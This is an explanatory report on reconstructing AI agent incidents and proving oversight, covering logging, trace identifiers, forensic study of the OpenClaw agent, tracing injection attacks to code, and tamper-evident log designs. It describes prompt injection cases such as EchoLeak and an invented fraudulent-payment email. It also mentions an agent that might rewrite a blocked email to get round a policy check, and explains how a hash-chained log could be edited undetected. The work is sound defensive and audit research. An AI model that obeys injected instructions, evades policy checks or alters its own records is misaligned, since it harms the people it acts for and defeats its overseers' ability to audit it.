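# Reconstructing AI agent incidents and proving human oversight to regulators and auditors

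## What has to be proved after an agent acts, and to whom

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps using software tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and buy supplies, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent causes harm, or an authority questions its actions, the company running it may have to show what the agent did, why, on whose authority and under what supervision. Most of the evidence is in records that software wrote while the agent worked. Reconstruction means using the surviving records to establish what an agent did, in what order and with what effect. It depends on how agents run and who keeps which records.

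### How an agent works

In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip by reading each photo, categorising the expense and filing it. If the company's system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may pause to ask whether to look up the expense policy.

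*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, in enough detail to show where the records come from. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to take one action through software, such as running a command or sending a payment. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the earlier text and sends everything to the model again. Each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so a later reader can match the two. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to end, and the transcript is the stored sequence of the run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

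A model's context is everything it could read when it chose an action. Models accept only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the context with a shorter version and continues from there. Part of that version is an encrypted block that the user cannot read. Codex also receives a readable summary of the reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action, but the rest of the trace is encrypted. A company can therefore keep everything its agent received from the model and still be unable to read some of it.

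Many agents also carry notes from one run to the next. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the disk of a machine running OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found the agent's memory in plain text files that both the agent and its user can edit. OpenClaw loads some of these files into its context when a session starts, so the same request can lead to different actions a month apart. It does not store the full context, so an investigator has to piece it together from other files.

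An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent, which has its own context and transcript. In OpenClaw, the first agent's instructions appear in the second agent's transcript under the label that normally marks a human user. Someone who had only that transcript could easily mistake those instructions for a person's request.

Finally, the harness can hold a tool call until a person approves it. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. However, people get used to approving requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figure reported by InfoQ (2026). The rate alone is not enough to tell whether users reviewed the prompts carefully and saw mostly harmless requests, or had stopped reading them.

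### An invented example: the licence payment

In this invented case, a manager asks an AI purchasing agent to renew the company's software licences for up to €20,000. The agent passes the payment to a second agent, which reads a supplier's email giving new bank details. A clerk approves the payment after four seconds, and €18,400 reaches a fraudster.

All of this could have happened without a malfunction. The sum was under the limit, and a person approved it. The email may have contained a prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent processes, or just a false account number, which fooled human bookkeepers long before AI. In a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), Arzu Abbasova argues that regulation has not yet settled who bears the loss in real cases.

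### Who holds the records

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically. An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets someone outside the team check what happened. In the licence case, no single party has enough records for a full audit trail. Under EU law, the deployer is the party that uses an AI system under its own authority, which here is the purchasing company. The provider is the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The model provider, which supplies the underlying model, may be a different company from the one that built the agent.

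| Party | What it probably holds | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer (the purchasing company) | Transcripts, instructions, tool calls, approval records, permission settings | The model's internals and training data; often the full reasoning trace |
| The model provider | The model, its training data and version history; prompts and responses for a limited time, if at all | Events inside the company's own systems |
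| The tools' owners (the bank, the email service) | Their own logs of the payment and the message | The agent's reasons for making the request |
| An affected third party (the supplier) | Its invoices, its real bank details, its own mailbox | Any view of the run |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a similar invented case, in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match its logs, prompts and tool calls but cannot look inside the model, so it reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The model provider traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over, later learns that the provider has already updated the model, and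 has low confidence in its conclusion. These grades are judgements about a made-up case, not measurements, but in real incidents too, the evidence that best explains what happened is often held by a party other than the one harmed.

Evidence may also be deleted before anyone looks for it. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a need to prevent harm requires it, according to its guide to data controls. For customers with a zero-retention arrangement, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff receive at most a signal about the type of suspicious activity, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a 30-day retention requirement for its Fable and Mythos models, with exceptions for customers under special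 arrangements. For its other models, Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default. If the purchasing company noticed the missing €18,400 six weeks later, its own copy of the transcript might be the only one left. A customer's own records can be short-lived too. OpenClaw, for example, deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old, although it keeps transcripts longer.

Neither company's retention terms cover what an agent sends to someone else's tool, where the tool owner's policy applies. Some facts exist only in the tool owner's records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a shopping cart's contents before, during and after an agent used it. The paper adds that users also hold evidence, such as which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. It recommends that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs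 by default for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for record-keeping. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning. Deployers should configure it for their own use and protect it against tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations. In the licence case, this is simple enough if both agents run on the purchasing company's systems. If a payments firm supplied the second agent, nobody may have taken responsibility for keeping the trail coherent.

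### Who asks for them

The first people to ask what an agent did usually work for the company itself, and they want to stop the damage and find out how far it reached. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, identifies at least four internal owners of an AI incident: the security team, the team that runs the AI platform, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. According to the paper, nobody responds if the four have not agreed beforehand who does what. It recommends that companies keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, the agent's searches of company data, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction.

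An auditor cares less about one bad payment than about whether the company's controls worked over the whole period, so the auditor wants to know which rules and permissions were in force at the time and what decisions people made under them. A regulator may get involved because the law required someone to report the incident, as the EU's AI Act does for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Several parties may each reconstruct the same event from their own records, as three did after a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

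Courts can order a company to produce more of its AI records than it expects. In a US copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and a district judge affirmed the order on January 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the ordinary US rules on handing evidence to an opponent apply to prompts and responses as they do to email. Transcripts that a company keeps for its own engineers may therefore have to be given to the opposing side in a lawsuit.

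Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that accountability needs a forum that can question, judge and require correction, and that a log is only evidence in that procedure. A full transcript may suit a developer, but it may also expose private data, and it would overwhelm a supplier who needs to know only which action involved them, on whose claimed authority the agent acted, and how to have the action corrected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records, covers the harder case in which two organisations disagree about whether an agent's action was authorised. A neutral outsider then has to be able to check the record without trusting either of them.

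### Five separate claims

Whoever is asking, the company's answer breaks down into five claims:

1. **This is what happened.** The agents made these tool calls, in this order, with these effects.
2. **The record is intact and complete.** Nobody has changed the records since the system wrote them (integrity), and no relevant event is missing (completeness).
3. **This is why it happened.** Something in the instructions, the context, the model or the surrounding software led to the action.
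4. **This person authorised it.** A chain leads back to the originating request, meaning the human instruction, schedule or event that started things, and to the authorising person, whose authority covered the action and who may be someone other than the requester. The grants of authority from that person to an agent, and on to further agents, are the delegation chain.
5. **Human oversight was working.** People were able, in practice, to understand, question, stop or reverse what the system did.

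Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so a convincing timeline doesn't settle the rest. The bank's statement can prove that €18,400 left the account even if somebody has since edited the agent's transcript. A complete, unaltered transcript can still leave the cause uncertain, because the reasoning trace is partial and a rerun may not repeat the behaviour. Meghnagi and colleagues note that the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next. Even if investigators establish that the email caused the misdirected payment, they would still have to find out whether a request to renew licences gave anyone authority to pay an account the company had never used. And if the clerk had full power to approve the payment, the approval could be valid under the company's rules even if the clerk checked nothing.

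In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a similar list of questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They too argue that each answer can fail while the others hold. They note that if a system never records approvals, nobody can determine from its records whether it obeyed a rule requiring approval, however many other events it logged, so the verdict is "undecidable" rather than compliance or violation.

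However, their scheme treats human approval mainly as an event to record. Under a rule that requires only "prior approval" for payments, the clerk's four-second review would comply. Oversight should therefore be a separate claim, but public evidence for it is thin. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces. Only 6 clearly described where a person or a rule could intervene before an action took effect, and only one clearly described how anyone could challenge the action afterwards. They picked the documents by hand and could not see undisclosed controls, so the counts cover only what is publicly documented.

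In the licence case, the investigators would face at least these questions:

- Which email did the second agent read, and did it have the supplier's old bank details to compare?
- Could someone have altered or deleted part of the record before the investigation began, and would anyone be able to tell?
- Did the email contain hidden instructions or only a false account number, and did it come from the supplier's real mailbox?
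- Did the manager's €20,000 limit cover a payment to a new account, and did that authority pass to the second agent?
- What was on the clerk's screen during those four seconds, and had the clerk ever refused a payment?

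## Establishing what the agent did

In the licence case, investigators have to trace the missing €18,400 back to the actions that moved it to find out which email the second agent read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three conditions that distinguish this work from ordinary engineering. It starts after an incident, its findings have to survive a challenge from a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract, and the investigator can rarely access the whole system.

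Monitoring produces much of the same data, but engineers use it to catch errors, delays and rising costs in a running system, and they can tolerate gaps. A company that keeps a full record of one run in a hundred can still see that failures have doubled, but it probably has no record of the run that paid the fraudster. *Agent Incident Forensics*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, advises companies to record every run and move older records to cheaper storage.

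Reconstruction also comes before explaining the agent's choices. In Gruber and Hilgert's procedure for OpenClaw, investigators establish what the agent did and when before they ask what caused it. It is too early to ask why the second agent relied on the email if nobody has checked whether it took the account number from there or from the company's supplier database.

### What to capture for each action

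Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that appear in a record from actions that an investigator can reconstruct from it. Their example is a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits both the query and the data it returned. In the licence case, a log entry such as "payment tool: success" would similarly leave out the amount and the account.

The list below draws mainly on their work, on the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues and on the tianpan.co post.

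| What to capture | What it should include | Use in the licence case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The full text sent to the model, after any shortening and with all inserted documents and tool results | Shows whether the model had the supplier's old bank details in front of it |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, harness version, randomness settings | Shows whether anyone changed the system before the investigation |
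| Tools and permissions | Tool descriptions and versions, credentials, spending limits in force | Shows whether the agent could pay a new account without a further check |
| Tool call | Tool name and full arguments, including failed and blocked attempts | Gives the amount and the account number |
| Result | Everything the tool returned, including errors | Gives the text of the email and the bank's confirmation |
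| Approval | Who approved or refused, and what the screen showed | Shows what the clerk had to go on |
| Time | Start and end of each step, and which clock supplied them | Puts the steps in order |
| Identifiers | Codes for the call, run, agent, user and outside transaction | Joins the company's records to the bank's |

EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the content matters. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could outline the attack but could not tell whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or had identified it correctly and followed it anyway. They wrote that to go further, investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the history of changes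 to Copilot's defences.

The context is the hardest item to capture. The prompt in a company's code is usually a template. Before it reaches the model, software adds retrieved documents and tool results and may cut older messages. The tianpan.co post recommends saving the final version exactly as the harness sent it. This would store the same long passages repeatedly, so the post suggests keeping each distinct text once under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and putting only the hash in each record.

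Settings are easier to store but easy to forget. Temperature, for example, controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. An investigator who knows the prompt but not the temperature may get a different answer on a rerun and wrongly conclude that the model has changed.

Standard monitoring software leaves much of this out unless someone changes its configuration. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, define common names for fields such as the agent's version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. The conventions make the standing instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the tool definitions opt-in. They warn that the messages probably contain personal data, and they advise against recording tool definitions by default because of their size. In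 the standard's example, the messages include a tool call's arguments and result, so a trace without messages may lack those too. The conventions for agents have no field for a human approval. They are still marked as in development, so the names may change.

Approvals and failed attempts can change the meaning of the final action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them. Similarly, if the purchasing company finds no refused payments in its records, there may have been none, or the software may not record them. Markers at the start and end of each phase might settle this, but the paper treats it as an open problem.

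Recording each call in detail doesn't have to slow an agent down much. The same paper reports tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts every tool call before it runs and stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and the decision to allow, block or hold the call. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were under about 23 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. A company also has to pay to store the records and protect the personal data in them. Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

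### How identifiers join the records

OpenClaw uses identifiers to pair tool calls with their results, and it also gives each run its own identifier. Its transcripts include the call identifiers and its runtime logs include both kinds, so an investigator can match entries between the two. These identifiers usually mean nothing outside the system that created them, so an investigator can follow a request through several systems only if those systems share a trace identifier.

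W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the main standards body for the web, defines a common format for this. One program sends the trace identifier to the next in a header, a short line of data attached to the request. http.dev's *Traceparent* lists the header's four fields: a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the previous step and a set of flags. Each program reads the header, records its own step, known as a span, and passes on an updated header. The spans form a tree and all carry the same trace identifier.

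In the licence case, this would work as follows:

1. The purchasing agent's harness creates a trace identifier and records its own step.
2. It sends the identifier along with the instructions to the second agent, whose harness records a new step and names the first as its parent.
3. The email tool and the payment tool each record a step with the second agent's step as parent.
4. An investigator searches for the trace identifier and gets all four records, including which step led to which.

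Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, notes that the agent's side and the tool's side produce separate traces by default. To link them, developers have to pass the identifier from one side to the other. A final MCP proposal specifies where the identifier goes in a message and what it is called, because traces break if two programs use different names. Some software already followed this convention, but according to Sessionize's *Distributed Tracing For MCP*, a conference listing, it became part of the standard only in the July 28, 2026 version.

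A trace identifier links records only as far as the first party that doesn't pass it on. A bank has no obligation to store a company's trace identifier, so the company would have to match its records to the bank's through the payment reference, which it has only if it kept the result of the payment call. The tianpan.co post recommends indexing records by customer, transaction and document as well as by trace, because an outsider's complaint is likely to include an invoice number and very unlikely to include a trace identifier.

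When log entries lack a shared identifier, investigators rely on timing to match them. Gruber and Hilgert found log entries listing the tools available to OpenClaw's model, but the entries didn't identify the session. They could usually assign an entry to a session because it appeared immediately after a run started. Matching by timing would be much less reliable on a server with dozens of runs starting every second.

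Identifiers can also disappear when someone copies an agent's output into an email or a support ticket. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly adjusts the model's word choices so that each agent's text carries a statistical signature. With groups of four to six agents, an auditor with the key could attribute 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only about 22–24%, although the alternatives reached at most 4%. The method can help establish which agent wrote a passage, but it cannot replace a missing record of an action such as a payment.

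### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert wanted to know which of these records an investigator could find on a machine after an agent had used it. They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data, then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They performed one action at a time, such as completing the setup, sending a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a sub-agent, and saved a disk image (a complete copy of the disk) after each one.

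Software compared each disk image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed in name, content or timestamp. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed. Since they knew what they had done between two images, they could match each trace to the action that left it. An investigator in a real case has only the final state of the disk, but can use the resulting catalogue to work back from traces to actions.

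They sorted the traces into five groups:

| Group | What it helps establish | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model worked towards an action | Reasoning text or summaries in the transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was set up to do and could do | Settings file and its backups, persona files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | Memory notes, user profile, search index |
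| Communication | Who exchanged what with it | Messages, uploaded files, chat-channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, sub-agent runs |

Transcripts fall into several groups at once, and the researchers consider them the richest source. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index, so the content survives.

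Investigators work from the agent's setup towards its actions, starting with the model, tools and permissions. OpenClaw keeps older copies of its settings file, so they can compare the last copy from before the incident with later ones. They then work out what the agent knew. If the agent read or edited one of its memory files, the transcript contains the operation and the text, so investigators can recover an earlier version of the file. The transcript does not record edits that a user made directly to the file.

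Investigators next examine the messages between the agent and its users. They need to separate the full transcript from what a user could see, because with some models OpenClaw displays only the final answer and hides the tool activity. They then build the timeline of actions from the paired calls and results, which for commands on the computer may include the duration and whether the command succeeded. Finally, they decide which request led to each action, a step Gruber and Hilgert class as interpretation rather than recovery of evidence.

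The study found several gaps:

- **The context.** Because OpenClaw does not store the full context, investigators can only look for a report of which memory files went into it, and this may be missing or describe only the latest state.
- **Runtime logs.** The cleanup that enforces the 24-hour limit runs when the program starts, so restarting the agent, an obvious reaction to an incident, can destroy evidence.
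- **Sub-agents.** The entry that records a sub-agent's task, start and end may vanish as soon as the sub-agent finishes or, by default, 60 minutes after its creation. The sub-agent's transcript often remains, and investigators can link it to the first agent through session identifiers.
- **Available tools.** OpenClaw does not explicitly log what the agent was able to do at a given moment. The tool lists that the researchers found were in the runtime logs, which are subject to the 24-hour rule.

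The same request also did not always leave the same traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who checked only the scheduler could wrongly conclude that the agent had never set a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts, however, stayed the same across attempts.

The researchers tested whether the five groups apply elsewhere by comparing them with published lists of traces from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, and from ChatGPT's mobile app. All the AI-specific traces fitted into the groups. However, the earlier AutoGen investigation had recovered no reasoning traces or structured records of actions, partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging. The groups are therefore a useful checklist, but an agent may leave no traces in some of them. The study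 covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. The researchers examined only the disk, not memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces last. OpenClaw changes quickly, so the file locations will probably go out of date well before the order of investigation does.

### Investigating with full, partial or no access

Gruber and Hilgert had the agent's entire disk but not the model behind it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access, and the first step in their process model is to establish which kind of access an investigator has. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and the process that produced it. Grey-box access covers the deployed system, including its logs, prompts, document stores and tool calls. With black-box access, the investigator has only inputs, outputs and timing, and has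 to ask for anything more.

| Phase | Full access (white-box) | Partial access (grey-box) | No internal access (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, settings, logs | Logs, prompts, stored documents, tool calls | Inputs, outputs, timing |
| Preservation | Signed copies of the model and its data | Dated copies of stores and settings that keep changing | Transcripts, times, reported version |
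| Analysis | Compare model versions; link behaviour to training examples | Match logs; test suspected injections; rerun available parts | Probe the model's behaviour; build a substitute model |
| Reporting | Causal findings, hard to explain in court | Partial findings, stated as probabilities | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's three levels of access, confidence in the findings rises with access, as in their case of the financial firm. This makes sense for questions about cause, but less so for what an agent did, because a model's weights contain no record of, for example, a payment. In the licence case, the purchasing company had only partial access, but it could establish the sequence of events better than a model provider that had every weight and training example but none of the company's tool-call records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept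 that real access is often mixed, and they intend the levels as a rough guide.

Their model also ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears, adapting a long-standing rule for computer investigations. From shortest-lived to longest-lived, the order is:

1. the working memory of the AI chips
2. the context sent to the model
3. network traffic and tool requests in transit
4. the memory of the host computer
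5. logs
6. document stores
7. the agent's saved actions and notes
8. the model's weights
9. the training data

Investigators should first collect the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. Much of this short-lived evidence survives only if someone set up recording before the incident. OpenClaw mostly fits the general ranking of evidence by lifespan, since its runtime logs disappear sooner than its transcripts. Its sub-agent entries are an exception because they belong to the agent's saved actions, which rank as longer-lived, but can be gone within an hour. Investigators should therefore check the actual deletion settings before relying on the ranking.

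Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. This would help in situations like the regulator's in their invented case, where the provider had already updated the model. Without that link, an outside investigator has to assume that the model under test is the one that caused the harm. Nobody has yet tried their workflow on a large set of real investigations, and they describe it as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard".

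### Tracing an attack to a place in the code

Even a good transcript can show that an agent retrieved a false document without showing which line of the program let it in, so developers may not know where to fix the software. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) try to find that line, which they call the compromise entry point and define as the function call (an instruction to run a named piece of code) that first brought the malicious content into the application.

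Their main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that researches questions and writes reports. A user complains that one report contains false information. The application's log lists the research plan, the web pages it visited and its requests to the model. From these, an analyst can rule out an error by the model and manipulated web pages, which leaves a poisoned file in the user's document collection. However, the source code has 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. Using the log to exclude irrelevant parts of the program only reduces the number to 1,518, which would take hours to check by hand.

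The researchers built a tool, Origin, to shorten this search. It uses taint analysis to follow data from each of these calls through the program's variables. It then sorts the program's functions by role, such as receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored information or assembling prompts. This sorting requires developers to label the functions that read from or write to information sources, which made up 2.4% to 8.9% of functions in the tests. An analyst first asks a broad question, for example whether stored documents can flow into a prompt and from there into an action, and then a narrow one about two specific variables. Origin returns a set of paths through the code from a possible entry point to the harmful effect.

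Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attack incidents in five open-source applications. The attacks used prompt injection, poisoned memory, poisoned documents or a combination, and the researchers knew the correct entry point for each. In all eight incidents, an analyst using Origin narrowed the candidates to the correct entry point alone. Five incidents took two queries each. The other three took four each because the attacker planted content in one session that caused harm in another. The broad queries reduced the part of the data-flow graph that the analyst had to inspect by 64–94%. The researchers also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct start and end points and checked whether they could confirm the path between them. Two failed on every incident, and the third partly succeeded on one.

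The user learns which file to remove, and the developers learn where to add a log entry so that the next investigation is quicker. But Origin was tested on just eight incidents, and only 70–88% of its function assignments were correct, depending on the application. More importantly, it is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. In agents like OpenClaw, the model chooses the next tool while running, so investigators generally cannot tell from the code which tool brought in the malicious content. If the second agent in the licence case chose to search the mailbox, rather than following a step fixed in the code, investigators would need the stored tool results instead.

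### A timeline of the licence payment

Suppose the purchasing company's ordinary application logs record each tool call's name, time and whether it succeeded, but not its content. The timeline below, with invented times, shows which events those logs would cover.

| Time | Event | Record that would show it | In ordinary logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:12 | The purchasing agent starts a run | Application log | Yes |
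| 09:00:12 | The manager's request sets a €20,000 limit | First agent's transcript | **No** |
| 09:00:40 | The agent hands the payment to a second agent, with instructions | Both transcripts | **No** |
| 09:00:55 | The second agent searches the mailbox | Application log | Yes |
| 09:00:57 | The search returns an email with new bank details | Tool result in the second agent's transcript; the mailbox | **No** |
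| 09:01:10 | The harness sends the model the text from which it will choose an account | Saved copy of the context | **No** |
| 09:01:20 | The second agent requests a payment of €18,400 to the new account | Tool call with full arguments | **No** |
| 09:01:21 | The approval screen appears to the clerk | Saved copy of the screen | **No** |
| 09:01:25 | The clerk approves | Approval record | **No** |
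| 09:01:26 | The payment tool reports success | Application log | Yes |
| Later | The money reaches an account that isn't the supplier's | Bank records | **No** |

The three rows marked "Yes" describe a routine renewal in which an agent started work, searched a mailbox and made a payment. Nothing in them would prompt anyone to investigate.

The two agents' transcripts would fill four of the gaps if the company can link the transcripts to each other. If the software stored a shared trace identifier, this takes one query. Otherwise, investigators would have to find the hand-off in the first transcript and match it to the instructions at the start of the second. The context at 09:01:10 is harder to recover. The transcript shows that the search returned the email, but if the harness shortened the conversation before the next request to the model, the supplier's old bank details may have dropped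 out. Only a saved copy of that request would show whether the details were still there.

The evidence of what the clerk saw depends on what the approval system recorded. If it stored only "approved", investigators could not tell whether the screen displayed the new account number or just the supplier's name and the amount. The four seconds may also be inaccurate. If 09:01:21 comes from a server and 09:01:25 from the clerk's laptop, a small difference between their clocks could mean that the clerk actually had one second, or ten.

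## Whether the record can be trusted

The timeline of the licence payment comes almost entirely from the purchasing company's own records, and the company could have a reason to change them. Before relying on a transcript, an investigator should check four properties:

- Integrity: the record is unchanged.
- Completeness: nothing is missing.
- Accuracy when written: each entry described its event correctly in the first place.
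- Known origin: the investigator can tell which person or program wrote the entry.

A record can have some of these properties and lack others. If the payment tool reported success when the bank had only queued the payment, the entry was wrong from the start, even if nobody altered it afterwards. If a colleague clicked "approve" on the clerk's unlocked laptop, the log lists the wrong person as the approver.

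### From "the log verifies" to "the record is true"

Many logging systems include a mathematical check that exposes later changes. It is tempting to argue that a log that passes must be true, but the argument needs five premises:

1. The log passes the check. This is easy to confirm, because anyone with a copy of the log can usually run the check again.
2. Nobody has altered the entries. This follows only if the people who could alter them could not also recalculate the check.
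3. Nothing is missing. This doesn't follow, because the check covers only the entries that the investigator received.
4. Each entry was accurate when written. The check has no bearing on this. A log that wrongly records "supplier paid" can pass it perfectly.
5. The entries come from the source they name. A digital signature can link an entry to a particular cryptographic key, but somebody else may have used the key.

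### How a hash chain exposes a change

The usual check is a hash chain. Changing one character of a text gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to write a different text with the same one. In a chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. In simplified notation, the formula in Shaw (2026), *No Decision Without a Record*, is:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

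H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The software has to write every record in a standard layout before hashing it, since even an extra space would change the hash.

Suppose the log of the licence payment has four records. After the fraud, somebody edits the third to make it look as if the money went to the supplier's real account. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

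| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The second agent searches the mailbox | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 2 | The search returns an email | e05b | e05b |
| 3 | Payment of €18,400 to account 4471, edited to 9920 | 3f92 | **b86d** |
| 4 | The payment tool reports success | 91d4 | **20ce** |

An investigator who recalculates the hashes finds that record 3 no longer matches its stored hash, 3f92. If the person who edited the record also replaces 3f92 with b86d, the mismatch moves to record 4, whose hash depended on 3f92. If they replace that hash too, the whole chain verifies again. The chain now ends in 20ce instead of 91d4, so the edit can be detected only if somebody else kept a copy of 91d4.

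Deleting records from the end is even easier. If somebody deletes record 4, the first three still match their hashes, so nobody has to recalculate anything.

Shaw measured this kind of loss in Oathpost, a program that allows or refuses each tool call and adds its decision to a hash chain before answering. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm each save slightly before the record reached the disk. Database crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that Oathpost had already sent out, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified, and Shaw noticed the losses only by comparing the chain with a separate list kept by the software that had made the requests.

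With the safer setting, where the database waits until the record is on disk, no decision that reached the requesting software went missing. This held across 70 runs, 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen processes and full storage. The chain also included 287 decisions whose requests never got an answer and 4,548 whose answers came after the deadline, so an entry that allows a payment does not prove that the payment went ahead. Shaw built both Oathpost and the checker, ran everything on one laptop and tested accidental faults, not deliberate tampering.

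### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The remedy for both a rewritten and a shortened chain is anchoring, which means regularly giving the latest hash to somebody the company does not control. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, includes a function that returns the latest hash for this purpose. It acknowledges that, without an outside copy, nobody can detect a privileged user's rewrite of the entire log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) anchors its records in a blockchain but notes that a timestamping service or a public append-only log would also work, although each requires trust in a different party. The outsider needs only the hash, so the company doesn't have to reveal the records.

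Anchoring protects only the records made before the last deposit. If the purchasing company deposits a hash at midnight and discovers the fraud at noon, somebody could have altered that morning's records without the hash revealing it. Oathpost periodically signs checkpoints that could serve as anchors, but in Shaw's exports, up to several hundred recent events at a time had no checkpoint yet.

### Merkle trees, signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

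To check one record in a hash chain, an auditor also needs all the records after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains it with four records. Software hashes each record, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then hashes the two new hashes into a single top hash. Changing any record changes the top hash.

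To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the company supplies record 3, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor uses these to compute the top hash and compares it with the one deposited earlier. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for about a million records. With the common SHA-256 function, that is 640 bytes. A regulator could check the licence payment without seeing the company's dealings with other suppliers.

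*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a related tree to handle an untrusted log keeper. Auditors repeatedly make the log keeper prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. This protects events recorded before the log keeper became dishonest, but one that was already dishonest at the time of the payment could have recorded anything.

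Other techniques cover different gaps:

| Technique | What it shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with an outside anchor | Nobody has changed the anchored records | Whether the log ever included every event |
| Merkle tree | A record belongs to the set behind a known top hash | Whether the set is complete |
| Digital signature | Somebody with a particular private key signed exactly this record | Who was using the key, and whether the record is accurate |
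| Trusted timestamp | The record existed in this form by a certain time | When the event happened, or whether it did |
| Write-once storage | Nobody changed the record after it arrived, if the storage works properly | What happened to it before it arrived |

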